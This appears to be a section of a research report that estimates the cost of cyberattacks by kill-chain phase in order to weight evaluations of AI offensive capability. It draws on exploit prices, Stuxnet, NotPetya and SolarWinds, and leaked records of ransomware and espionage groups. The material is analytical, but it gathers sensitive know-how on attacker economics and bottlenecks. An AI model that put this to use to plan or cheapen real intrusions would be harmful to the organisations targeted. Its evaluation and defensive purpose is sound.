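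Criminals trade products ranging from complete access to a company to exploit code alone. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* reports that access sells for more than an n-day exploit because the seller has already done the hard work. The price of access includes the exploit the seller used, so an analyst who adds a separate price for the exploit counts exploitation twice. *Dark deals* explains that code for some n-days is free because researchers publish working demonstrations to persuade developers and users to fix the flaws.

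Criminals can also rent malware, phishing and spam services and hire developers. In MalwareTech, Marcus Hutchins argues that nearly all of these cost less than building and running an equivalent with AI, and work better. He gives no prices, but he is right to compare AI with existing services. The most AI can save an attacker in a phase is the price of the cheapest service that already does the job, which may be far less than the cost of doing the work by hand.

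### Work that nobody sells

Many parts of an attack have no market price. A tool built for one factory has only one possible buyer. Nobody sells months of observation of a chosen target, or the judgement to recognise which of a million files matters. Criminal groups that agree in advance to share a victim's ransom never need to put a price on the access, and the partners behind the 22-second hand-offs reported by Mandiant may work this way.

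Tools that states develop themselves also have no market price. *Confirmed Historical Prices* found no confirmed exploit purchase by Iran or North Korea, although North Korean hackers used two zero-days in 2024 that Microsoft believes they developed themselves.

If an analyst treats missing prices as zeros, the phases with active markets will dominate the profile. Suppose an attacker buys an exploit for $100,000 and spyware for $50,000, then spends 75 human-days studying the victim and searching its network. If the exploit is the only component of weaponization, that phase accounts for two-thirds of the cost when the analyst counts only prices. Including the human-days at $2,000 each lowers its share to one-third. Prices can replace labour estimates for some phases, but the others still need human-days.

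### What an exploit costs an AI system

AI could make more software worth attacking by reducing the fixed cost of developing an exploit. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that this cost is much the same however many people use a program, so attackers concentrate on popular software. If an exploit costs $30,000 and earns $500 per victim, it needs 60 victims to pay for itself. If the cost falls to $300, one victim is enough, and programs with few users become worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI is already lowering the barrier, but theirs is a position paper with no cost figures.

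The cost per exploit should include failed attempts, and zero-days and n-days differ most in the cost of those failures. In a hypothetical example, an AI system runs 1,000 searches at $100 each, finds 20 flaws, and spends $500 on each flaw to produce four working exploits in total. Each successful search cost only $100, but the total is $110,000, or $27,500 per zero-day exploit, which is close to RAND's estimate for a human. If the system started with 20 flaws that others had already published, it would spend only $10,000 to produce four exploits, or $2,500 per n-day exploit.

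The evaluation closest to this kind of work is AISI's Zero Energy network, where the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and included original security research. RAND's $29,900 for human labour would pay for 178 such runs. If each attempt to find and exploit a flaw in commercial software also cost $168, the model could fail 177 times for each success and still match the human labour cost. That assumption is very uncertain, because Zero Energy is a simulation and a run covers a whole intrusion. Researchers have also often searched popular software for years, which makes the remaining flaws harder to find.

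AI can save attackers little on weaponizing n-days that already have free public exploit code. It should save them the most on writing exploits for flaws that have a patch but no public exploit code, and on finding new flaws. Evaluators should therefore test these two tasks separately and give each its own weight.

### Whether prices have moved

Advertised prices do not yet show a collapse. SC Media reported that Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android in 2024, and the news site ForkLog found the same maximums in 2026. *Confirmed Historical Prices* cites an academic estimate that brokers' published maximums had risen by about 44% a year. At that rate, $7 million would have become $14.5 million within two years, so Crowdfense's advertised maximums, at least, have stopped growing. But a broker can leave an old list on its website while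 it negotiates different prices in private. TrendAI also consulted the list in April 2026, too early for it to reflect most of that year's progress in AI.

AI won't necessarily lower exploit prices. It makes exploits easier to produce, which increases supply, but it also helps defenders find and fix the same flaws, which shortens an exploit's life. Fortune credits Anthropic's Mythos with exposing thousands of zero-days, and each one that a vendor patches is worth much less to anyone who was keeping it secret. Ellis expects AI to speed up both attackers and defenders.

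For a spy who needs continuous access, the relevant figure is the exploit's price divided by the number of years it works. A $1 million exploit that lasts 6.9 years costs about $145,000 a year. If the price fell to $300,000 but a patch arrived after a year, the annual cost would roughly double. A criminal who needs the exploit for only a week would save the full $700,000.

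## Reconstructed costs of Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds

Much of what a state spends on its most ambitious operations goes to work that nobody sells. Researchers have tried to estimate the cost of such operations from the evidence they leave behind. Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds left more evidence than most. Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran from about 2007 to 2010, NotPetya destroyed data on computers around the world in 2017, and SolarWinds was an espionage operation discovered in 2020.

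### Rebuilding a cost from traces

The malicious program is often the best evidence. Analysts can see what it does, which products it works on and often when its authors finished it. They can also estimate how many programmers it needed. They can't see abandoned versions, or the work of people who wrote no code. Official findings and company filings add dates and identify victims. Indictments add names and roles, but prosecutors may keep their evidence secret. Journalists can reach insiders, some of whom want credit for a success.

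An analyst usually has to guess some of the labour or purchases to reach a total, so it matters how well each figure is supported. A figure is documented if someone recorded it directly, such as a date in a company's timeline. It is estimated if someone derived it from evidence by reasoning that others can check, and guessed if it is a judgement or a reported total without a published calculation. Prosecutors' claims are at best estimates until a court has tested them.

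Most reconstructed costs are probably too low. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, points out that intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of an intrusion's cost. Training exercises don't supply this data either. An organiser of the US National Security Agency's yearly defence exercise told Slayton that the agency did not count intrusion attempts because recording them would distract the people making them.

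### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, and journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the fullest technical account, describes two different attacks. The earlier version, which someone submitted to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The later one, from 2009, changed the speed of their rotors and was far simpler. Langner believes both were meant to wear the machines out early, so that Iran would blame its own unreliable equipment.

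The pressure attack required detailed knowledge of how Natanz controlled its gas. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton's policy brief for International Security, calls intelligence "the great expense" of Stuxnet. Engineers pass on much of what they know about a plant without writing it down, so the attackers could not get it all from computers and needed human spies. The knowledge could also go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the pressure attack useless. Reconnaissance at Natanz could therefore be a recurring cost, even with only one target.

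Langner concludes that Stuxnet's attackers must have practised on a working copy of a centrifuge group with real uranium gas inside, because empty centrifuges would have reacted differently. He infers this from the program's complexity, but David Sanger of The New York Times has also reported tests on centrifuges that Libya gave up in 2003. A group at Natanz had 164 centrifuges. The arms-control analyst Geoffrey Forden estimated in 2009 that one cost about $20,000, so a full group would have cost about $3.3 million. Using Libya's centrifuges may have saved much of that, but the estimate excludes the uranium, the building, the control equipment and the specialists who ran it all.

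The later version of Stuxnet is documented to have used four zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in Windows. Langner found that only this version used zero-days, and that neither version needed them to manipulate the plant's controllers because the products' ordinary features were enough. RAND gives $50,000 to $100,000 as the typical price of a zero-day on the government market, so four would have cost $200,000 to $400,000.

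**Delivery past an isolated network.** The plant's control systems had no internet connection. According to Langner, someone had to install the first version directly or get an infected file to an engineer who worked on the controllers. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) summarises a two-year investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant, which reported that a Dutch agent released Stuxnet inside the Iranian nuclear complex. The later version could spread by itself, and contractors unwittingly carried it in on their own equipment. Langner suspects the attackers had lost their direct access by then.

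If so, the zero-days partly replaced a human courier. They also made the program much more conspicuous. A small Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010, by which time it had infected roughly 100,000 computers. The price of the exploits therefore doesn't include the higher risk of losing the whole operation.

Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* estimates that a core team of five to ten people spent six months programming Stuxnet, not counting managers, quality assurance staff and whoever set up the test systems. Symantec's longer analysis, *Stuxnet Dossier*, adds that the team would first have needed the plant's control-system designs, perhaps stolen by an insider or by an earlier version of the program.

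The table converts the programmers' time at the $2,000 a day used in the Google survey, assuming 125 working days in six months.

| Item | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Core programming | 625–1,250 human-days, or $1.25–2.5 million | Estimated |
| Four zero-days at typical prices | $200,000–400,000 | Estimated |
| 164 test centrifuges, if bought | $3.3 million | Estimated |
| Share of development cost spent on hiding the attack | Well over 50% | Guessed |
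| Whole campaign, according to Slayton | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Estimated |
| Whole campaign, according to Costin Raiu | $20 million | Guessed |
| Development, according to de Volkskrant | $1 billion | Guessed |

The highest total is 50 times the lowest. Slayton's total comes from the most careful study, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), which also estimates that Iran spent only tens of millions on defence. Slayton calls the results "order-of-magnitude estimates" and says that one purpose of the work was to show how uncertain such figures are. Raiu formerly led research at the security company Kaspersky, but his figure is weak evidence because it comes from an online exchange quoted in a reader's comment on Cluley's *Stuxnet*.

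Despite that range, the exploits look like a small part of the cost. Four zero-days at $100,000 each make up 0.2% of a $200 million campaign and 2% of a $20 million one. The share reaches 20% only with Raiu's low total and a price of $1 million per exploit, which brokers have recently offered for the most powerful kind of Windows exploit.

The itemised costs in the table come to at most $6.2 million, or about 3% of $200 million. If Slayton's total is roughly right, nearly all the money went on work with no itemised cost, probably spying on the plant, running the tests and getting the program inside. Langner similarly says the developers needed a state's resources for intelligence, infiltration and "most of all for testing".

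Slayton and Langner thus disagree about whether intelligence or testing cost more, and no public evidence settles it. Langner's figure for concealment doesn't help, because it overlaps with testing. In a passage quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013), Langner says most of the spending on concealment went into the pressure attack, including the test centrifuges. An analyst who listed concealment and testing as separate costs would count those centrifuges twice.

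Both accounts suggest that the usual label for Stuxnet, a zero-day attack, is misleading. Rodriguez and colleagues classify it this way, and the bottlenecks they list for such attacks include finding the flaw, writing a reliable exploit and keeping the flaw secret, but not testing on physical equipment. An evaluator who used that list to choose tests for Stuxnet-like attacks would concentrate on exploits and miss much of what made Stuxnet expensive.

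The last phases, command and control and actions on objectives, took little labour because Stuxnet had to work without an operator. It carried on as designed after Iran cut it off from its control servers in August 2010. The developers had done the work for these phases beforehand, through programming and testing. A cost profile would put most of that work under weaponization, even though it was meant to replace a human operator inside the plant.

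Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replies that it deserves study because other states want to do the same thing. Both points are reasonable, but Valeriano's matters more for setting weights, since one exceptional operation can't represent sabotage in general. Langner expects imitators to spend far less, because they may not care about hiding and because a control engineer's knowledge of one power station applies to others with the same equipment. If concealment took more than half of Stuxnet's development cost, an unconcealed attack of the same kind would cost less than half as much to develop.

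Intelligence and testing were expensive, but neither was a barrier for these attackers. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so a few hundred million dollars was unlikely to deter the attackers. An operation at that price would be too expensive for almost any criminal group.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Paying the ransom did not bring the data back. The United States and Britain attribute the attack to Russian military intelligence.

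The hardest part of exploiting the flaw was finding it, and someone else had already done that for NotPetya's attackers. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, an exploit from the US National Security Agency that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had patched the flaw in March, so it was an n-day, but many organisations had not installed the patch. The attackers also used a freely available tool for stealing passwords. They still had to build the exploit and the tool into a working program.

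NotPetya's delivery cost the attackers little per victim because they had broken into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in the country used to file taxes. The Slovak security company ESET found a back door in three M.E.Doc updates, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Breaking in and keeping access for more than two months were fixed costs. After that, the attackers could reach customers through the update system at almost no extra cost, and NotPetya spread between machines by itself.

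The attackers skipped most of the work in other phases. They did not need to study each victim, since companies that used M.E.Doc usually did business in Ukraine. The destructive program did not have to survive on a machine for months or wait for instructions. It needed no operator to choose files, because it made whole machines unusable. This approach gave the attackers less control over the program, which spread to companies far from Ukraine, including some in Russia.

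The labour is much harder to reconstruct. A US indictment from 2020 names four Russian officers as developers of NotPetya's components, and Maschmeyer puts the preparation at six months. If all four worked full time for those six months, they would have put in 500 human-days, which would cost $1 million at $2,000 a day or $100,000 at $200 a day. These totals are guesses, because the indictment does not record how long each officer worked, and the calculation leaves out managers and whoever else helped to break into the software supplier.

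The usual figure for NotPetya, more than $10 billion, is an estimate of the damage to victims. It comes from a White House assessment that former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to Wired. Even if the attackers spent $1 million, the damage was more than 10,000 times as much. That ratio indicates how destructive the attack was, but it can't be used to work out which phase was expensive for the attackers.

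Damage depends largely on events that attackers neither pay for nor control. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost nearly all the servers that held its network's user accounts and permissions. One copy survived because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected it, according to Wired. Without the power cut, Maersk would probably have recovered more slowly and lost more money, but the attackers would have spent the same. Likewise, if every company had installed Microsoft's patch in March, the same attack would have caused much less harm.

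The damage done by attacks like NotPetya is a good reason to include them in a test suite, but an evaluator can't use it to decide how much of the suite should go to delivery and how much to malware development.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Spies got into the company and hid a back door in an Orion update, which customers installed as they would any other. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Most of the dates below come from the company's own investigation.

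| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest suspected activity at SolarWinds | Estimated |
| 4 September 2019 | First access in the company's original timeline | Documented |
| 12 September–4 November 2019 | Attackers practise altering the software with test code | Documented |
| 20 February 2020 | Attackers complete the back door and begin inserting it | Documented |
| 26 March 2020 | The tainted update becomes available | Documented |
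| 4 June 2020 | Attackers remove their program from the company's build machines | Documented |
| 8 December 2020 | The security company FireEye announces that it has been robbed | Documented |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the back door | Documented |
| 13 December 2020 | The operation becomes public | Documented |

The January date became public in May 2021, when the company's chief executive said that investigators had found earlier signs of the attackers. In the original timeline, the tainted update came 204 days after first access, and SolarWinds found out 261 days after that. Nobody has published how many people worked on the attack during these periods, or whether anyone was developing the back door throughout the 108 days from the end of the trial until the back door was finished.

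The 53-day SolarWinds trial served the same purpose as Stuxnet's test centrifuges but cost far less. Stuxnet's developers needed a replica because they could not practise unnoticed at Natanz, whereas the SolarWinds attackers could test their changes inside the company's own systems. Testing mattered in both campaigns, and its cost depended mainly on whether the attackers could use the real target.

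#### From 18,000 customers to about 100

SolarWinds told investors in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the tainted update. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or about one victim for every 165 possible recipients. The share may have been lower, because the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency had said in January that about 30% of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

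The difference between the two groups matters because each additional recipient of the update took the attackers almost no work, while each additional victim whose email or files they wanted to read required people to choose it, enter its network and search. If each such victim took 30 human-days, which is a guess, following up 109 victims would take 3,270 human-days, or 13 people working for a year. Following up all 18,000 recipients would take 540,000 human-days, or 2,160 people working for a year.

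Skilled labour may therefore have limited the number of victims, even though delivery had succeeded on a large scale. The attackers may also have wanted few victims, because most of the 18,000 were probably of no interest to a spy and every extra intrusion gave another defender a chance to notice.

#### Microsoft's thousand engineers

The best-known estimate of the labour behind SolarWinds comes from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. In February 2021 he told the American television programme 60 Minutes that when Microsoft asked itself how many engineers had probably worked on the attacks, the answer was "certainly more than 1,000". He repeated the estimate to the US Senate that month.

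Microsoft did not publish a calculation, so its figure is a guess, although the company had unusually good evidence. It is also unclear what the figure counts. A thousand people would put in 5,000 human-days if each worked on the operation for a week, and 250,000 if each worked on it for a year. Divided among 109 victims, the larger total is almost 2,300 human-days per victim. By comparison, Mandiant's red teams take less than a week on average to reach their objectives in a client's network.

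The size of the program doesn't require a thousand engineers either. Smith said the attackers had rewritten 4,032 lines of Orion's code, which is about four lines per engineer, although a few lines can take a lot of work if they have to remain hidden. Microsoft was also a victim, and its failure to notice the attack is easier to excuse if the attacker was very large. Smith could still be right, because the number could include people who built other tools, ran servers or analysed stolen documents, perhaps across several operations.

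The Google survey, in which SolarWinds was an outlier, implies a much smaller effort. Its published averages work out to about 1,280 to 3,300 human-days for actions on objectives, which a thousand engineers could finish in less than four days. Neither estimate is reliable enough to correct the other, so an analyst who needs a labour total for SolarWinds should use a wide range and not treat a thousand full-time engineers as the central estimate.

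### The three campaigns by phase

No public source breaks down the cost of any of these campaigns by phase, so the ratings in the table are guesses, based on the evidence above, about each phase's share of the attackers' effort.

| Phase | Stuxnet | NotPetya | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | High: secret details of one plant | Low: one supplier stood in for thousands of victims | Medium: study of the supplier, then of selected customers |
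| Weaponization | High: programming and test centrifuges | Medium: new program, borrowed exploit | High: a back door that passed as Orion code |
| Delivery | High: agents, then contractors | Medium once, almost nothing per victim | Medium once, almost nothing per recipient |
| Exploitation | Low: four zero-days, only in the later version | Low: leaked exploit | Low: customers trusted the update |
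| Installation | Low: automatic | Almost none | Medium: further tools for selected victims |
| Command and control | Low: worked without instructions | Almost none for the destructive program | Medium: hidden channels for months |
| Actions on objectives | Low: automatic | Low: automatic | High: manual work in about 100 organisations |

Exploitation is rated low in every column, though for different reasons. When attackers develop their own zero-day, this scheme counts that work mostly as weaponization and only the use of the zero-day as exploitation, so a low rating doesn't mean that flaws are easy to find. The ratings show that these three attacks depended at least as much on access to trusted people, suppliers and equipment as on finding flaws, though such famous attacks may not be typical.

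Several cells also depend on how the analyst separates the phases. Stuxnet's developers wrote its self-spreading code during weaponization, but the code's purpose was delivery. Rodriguez and colleagues have the same difficulty, listing "content injection" among their tested techniques under both weaponization and command and control. The altered Orion software is the most expensive item that could fit more than one phase.

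### Which phase the altered software belongs to

An analyst could assign the work of altering Orion to at least three phases. It could be weaponization, because it combined a malicious program with something customers would accept; delivery, because the altered software carried the back door to them; or installation, because the attackers had to leave a lasting program on SolarWinds' build machines. Rodriguez and colleagues mention supply chain attacks as a way of distributing malware, which suggests delivery, but they don't publish how their experts divided the SolarWinds work among the phases.

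The choice can change the weights considerably. In the invented profile below, a similar operation takes 1,000 human-days, including 200 spent altering the supplier's software. The last three columns show each phase's share when the analyst assigns those 200 days to weaponization, delivery or installation.

| Phase | Other work, human-days | Weaponization | Delivery | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
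| Reconnaissance | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weaponization | 150 | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Delivery | 20 | 2% | 22% | 2% |
| Exploitation | 30 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Installation | 100 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Command and control | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Actions on objectives | 300 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Delivery passes the 10% threshold for a bottleneck only if it includes the altered software. Suppose an AI model scores 80% on tests of weaponization, 20% on delivery, 40% on installation and 50% on everything else. If each phase is weighted by its share of the cost, the same model's overall score for the same attack is 59% under the first assignment, 47% under the second and 51% under the third.

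Treating the operation as two intrusions removes some of the confusion. The attackers first broke into SolarWinds, where their objective was to alter its software, and then used the altered software as a weapon against its customers. The same 200 days are the last phase of one kill chain and part of the second phase of another, so an analyst has to count them only once. Using two chains also separates the fixed cost of breaking into the supplier from the work repeated for each customer. It may also help explain the survey's odd result for SolarWinds. If the experts' instructions placed the work inside the supplier under actions on objectives, that phase would have looked unusually large.

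An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by assigning the 200 days to skills before phases. To alter the software, the attackers had to understand an unfamiliar build system, write code that the supplier's engineers would not notice, and stay hidden for months. If the evaluator divides the 20% among tests of those three skills, the model gets the same score whichever phase the analyst assigns the days to.

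## Cost profiles of espionage, ransomware and hacktivist operations

Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds were state operations, and outsiders had to reconstruct what they cost. Leaked internal records show what some attackers paid in wages and bills. The most complete records come from the ransomware gangs Conti and Black Basta and the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon.

### Conti's payroll

Conti operated from early 2020 to mid-2022. A Ukrainian researcher published its internal messages in February 2022, after the group declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, count 168,740 messages among 450 user IDs over 20 months, with a gap of about ten weeks. They warn that one person may have used several IDs.

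The number of employees is less certain. The journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2022), reports that a manager called Mango counted 62 staff on 18 July 2021 and 87 salaried staff on 30 July. Trend Micro's *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business* puts the whole organisation at about 350 people.

*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a monthly payroll that Mango sent to Conti's leader. The shares and averages below are calculated from that payroll.

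| Team | People | Monthly pay | Share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | 66.6% | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | 16.0% | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | 8.5% | $2,083 |
| Open-source intelligence | 4 | $9,000 | 6.2% | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | 2.7% | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | 100% | $1,806 |

The averages fit Krebs on Security's finding that most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, although Mango said some coders made $5,000 to $10,000. *Conti leaks*, Patrick's news report on a study at Deakin University in Australia, gives $10,000 to $20,000 a month as typical pay for new employees. That can't be right for the people on Mango's list, who would have cost at least $810,000 a month at that rate.

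The average wage comes to about $87 a day, assuming 250 working days a year. The Google survey assumed $2,000 a day, which is 23 times as much. Low wages make purchases look large by comparison. Another article by Krebs on Security (2022) reports that Conti spent $60,000 to get a licence for Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for authorised mock attacks. The tool's maker vets its customers, so half of the money went to a company that secretly bought the licence for the gang. The $60,000 would have paid for about 690 human-days at Conti's wages, but only 30 at the survey's rate.

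Wages still made up most of the total. Gray and colleagues labelled the 666 Bitcoin addresses in the leak by purpose and traced the payments to them. Salary addresses received $21.9 million, reimbursement addresses received $3.8 million, and addresses used for both received $5.4 million. Wages therefore accounted for between 70% and 88% of recorded expenses, depending on how much of the $5.4 million was salary. Trend Micro's *Wages Dominate Cybercrime Groups' Operating Expenses* (2023) gives 80% for a typical large criminal group.

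The salary total is hard to reconcile with the payroll. A total of $21.9 million over 20 months is about $1.1 million a month, or 7.5 times Mango's figure. Gray and colleagues think Mango's list covered only one part of Conti, but even 350 people on the average wage would have cost only about $630,000 a month. Some of the rest may be bonuses or shares of ransoms; Gray and colleagues link $1.2 million to one senior manager, Tramp. The wage rates are therefore a more reliable guide to Conti's labour costs than the total.

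### From departments to phases

Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022) describes what each department did. The last column below shows where each department's work falls in the kill chain, as closely as the descriptions allow.

| Department | Main work | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | Malicious programs and the software that controls them | Weaponization, command and control |
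| Testers and crypters | Checking and disguising programs so that security products miss them | Weaponization |
| Reverse engineers | Studying other groups' tools and looking for flaws | Weaponization |
| System administrators | Servers, domain names and accounts | Command and control |
| Offensive team | Getting from one infected machine to control of the network | Actions on objectives |
| Researchers and negotiators | Setting and collecting the ransom | None |
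| Human resources | Finding and keeping staff | None |

Conti had no delivery department because it seems to have contracted out most of its spam. The payroll also doesn't divide the main team by job, so an analyst can't assign two-thirds of the wages to a phase. The separate reverse-engineering team suggests that weaponization accounts for a large share, but an analyst would have to guess the percentage.

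Much of Conti's weaponization work was continuous. A manager told a new tester that Microsoft updated its built-in antivirus program about every four hours and that staff had to recheck Conti's programs after each update. Like the cost of maintaining an exploit, this cost depends on how long the gang operates rather than how many victims it has. A test in which an AI model has to write one undetected program covers only the start of this work.

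Conti's command and control was cheap but easily disrupted. One employee asked for $960 to cover two weeks of upcoming renewals. The same employee once forgot to pay for a domain name and thought the gang had probably lost control of infected machines as a result. Krebs on Security found that such lapses happened repeatedly. Under the 10% rule in the Google survey, a phase this cheap might not count as a bottleneck, even though Conti kept losing potential victims there.

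Conti often did reconnaissance late, studying many victims only after delivery and installation had succeeded. On an average day, it had access to tens of thousands of infected computers, and it paid for services that helped show which of them belonged to large companies. For this kind of attacker, the useful skill is picking out valuable victims from a long list of machines. A test in which the model researches one named company before attacking it does not measure that skill.

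### Operators and affiliates

A gang like Conti has operators, who maintain the malicious software, and affiliates, who use it against victims for a share of the ransom. Gray and colleagues examined 32 addresses that had received Conti ransoms. At 17 of them, the money was immediately split in two by an exact percentage. The part they attribute to Conti ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%.

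An affiliate would therefore commonly receive $800,000 of a $1 million ransom. That share includes profit and a reward for risk as well as the cost of the affiliate's labour, but it shows how much of the attack is missing from Conti's payroll. Affiliates find a way into the victim's network, spread through it, copy the data and often negotiate. Check Point Research counted at least 700 victims, so Conti's recorded expenses of $31.2 million come to about $45,000 per known victim, excluding the affiliates' own spending.

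Operators and affiliates have different cost profiles for the same ransomware attack. Operators pay for weaponization and its upkeep. Affiliates get the software almost free and spend time and money on gaining access to the network and working inside it. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of leaked records from another ransomware gang, describes a low-tier affiliate programme priced at $777, about nine human-days at Conti's average wage.

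An evaluator who fears that AI will bring more affiliates into existing gangs should therefore put most of the weight on delivery and the work inside networks. If the concern is that AI will let a few people operate without a gang, weaponization, including the continual retesting, deserves much more weight.

### After the kill chain: collecting and laundering the ransom

A ransomware gang earns nothing from encrypting a victim's machines until somebody pays. The kill chain has no phase for obtaining payment, although Conti assigned staff, offices and software to it.

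Conti's researchers looked up each victim's revenue, insurance and board members so that the gang could set a demand the company might meet. One employee asked for subscriptions to two business databases, which Trend Micro estimates cost about $20,000 a year together. According to Check Point Research, negotiators and these researchers earned between 0.5% and 1% of each ransom. On a $1 million payment, that is $5,000 to $10,000, or roughly three to five and a half months of Conti's average pay. Another Conti member claimed to know a journalist who would pressure victims for 5% of the ransom.

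Laundering is harder to price. Patrick reports that Conti used contractors for it, but none of the studies of the leak gives their fee. Gray and colleagues traced $44.9 million in ransom payments to three cryptocurrency exchanges. Two of them, Huobi and Binance, require customers to prove their identity, though criminals have avoided this by trading through other firms' accounts. Conti's staff also sent large sums to regulated exchanges, so they seem to have accepted some risk of identification for convenience. As an illustration, a launderer who took 10% of a $1 million ransom would receive $100,000, more than twice Conti's recorded expenses per victim.

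Conti also spent money on recruitment. Its human resources manager and six specialists spent thousands of dollars a month on access to job-hunting sites. Staff turnover was high because the work was repetitive and badly paid. Some programmers didn't know they were working for criminals, and the leader planned to offer a raise to those who found out. Trend Micro also found $26,000 a month in rent for two offices, equivalent to 18% of Mango's payroll.

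A suite built only on the seven phases would give no weight to the skills needed to turn access into money, so an evaluator could add an eighth stage for them. The evaluator could test these skills by asking a model to estimate what a company would pay or to hold a long negotiation with a simulated victim.

### Black Basta

Black Basta's messages leaked on 11 February 2025. In *Behind Black Basta*, Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues (2025) analyse about 200,000 of them, from September 2023 to September 2024. Members appear to have lived in one office under a strict leader. They discussed how to use new flaws within days of disclosure.

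Black Basta put a lot of human work into delivery. An executive at the security company Intel 471, writing in CyberScoop's *How ransomware syndicates weaponize corporate-style organization*, describes a team that phoned victims' employees from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. Moscow time, roughly the working day in New York. The gang also hired outside phone operators and spammers. Each call takes somebody's time, so delivery had a much higher marginal cost than in NotPetya.

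Black Basta's negotiations took up to two weeks. The gang collected at least $107 million from attacks on 520 victims, or about $206,000 per victim, counting those that paid nothing. Its requests for server money resembled Conti's, according to Cloudflare's *Black Basta’s blunder*, but none of these accounts includes a payroll, so a cost profile for the gang would be mostly guesswork.

The leader's time may have been the gang's scarcest resource. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta's Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* reports that he coordinated the members, developed new ways to break in, joined attacks and handled negotiations. If so, an extra day of his time was worth far more to the gang than an extra day of a caller's, whatever each earned. Analysts disagree about how well he used his time. SecurityWeek contrasts accounts of a structured, professional business with the security company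 Prodaft's description of a gang struggling with internal conflict. Prodaft's Halit Alptekin told Communications of the ACM that fights over money made the group less stable.

### Espionage for hire

i-Soon's files appeared online in February 2024. They include price lists, contracts and chats in which employees complain about low pay. When the US Department of Justice charged eight of them in March 2025, it said the company had sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries. Sometimes a ministry had ordered the theft. In other cases i-Soon broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards, so its successful sales also had to cover the thefts nobody wanted.

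i-Soon's prices, such as $55,000 for data from a Vietnamese ministry, say little about labour without a wage to divide them by. That fee would cover 27 human-days at the Google survey's rate and more than 600 at Conti's. If i-Soon's staff were paid as badly as they said, the company could afford a lot of slow manual work on a contract of this size.

Spies have to do two kinds of slow work that ransomware gangs mostly avoid. They have to stay hidden for as long as the victim is of interest. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage was 122 days in 2025. They also have to find what matters in the data they steal. A gang can threaten to publish 180 gigabytes of files without reading them, but a ministry that pays for intelligence wants the few documents relevant to its questions.

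Both costs grow with time:

human-days = A + m(h + s)

The total work of an intrusion is A + m(h + s), where A is the work of getting in, m is the number of months inside, h is the monthly work of staying hidden and s is the monthly work of sorting. Suppose getting in takes 20 human-days, staying hidden takes two a month and sorting takes six a month. After two and a half months, the combined work of staying hidden and sorting exceeds the work of getting in. After a year, the total is 116 human-days, of which sorting accounts for 62%, staying hidden for 21% and getting in for 17%.

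The figures are invented, and a spy who wants one known document may have almost nothing to sort. But the example shows how a long operation can be expensive even if the break-in was easy. The kill chain ends when the attacker copies the files, so an evaluator who follows it closely would test whether a model can steal an archive, but not whether it can find the important page in it.

### Volunteer denial-of-service attacks

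Hacktivists attack for a political cause, and some never enter the victim's network. In a denial-of-service attack, they use many computers to send a website so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't reach it. They skip installation and actions on objectives inside the network, and their reconnaissance may consist only of choosing a website from the news.

The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) has attacked governments and companies in this way since 2022. Its supporters run a program called DDoSia on their own computers, and the group supplies the list of targets. When European police acted against the group in July 2025, Europol estimated that it had more than 4,000 supporters and said the group had also built a network of several hundred servers. According to US prosecutors, the group published a daily ranking of its volunteers and paid the top ones in cryptocurrency.

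Writing DDoSia was a fixed cost. The recurring work is to attract volunteers, keep them interested and announce each attack, since an outage of a few hours has little political effect if nobody hears about it. Recruitment and publicity may well cost more than the attacks themselves, but no leaked accounts confirm this. Paid staff apparently did some of the work too. In December 2025 the Department of Justice alleged that employees of an organisation set up by the Russian state had developed DDoSia and helped to run the group.

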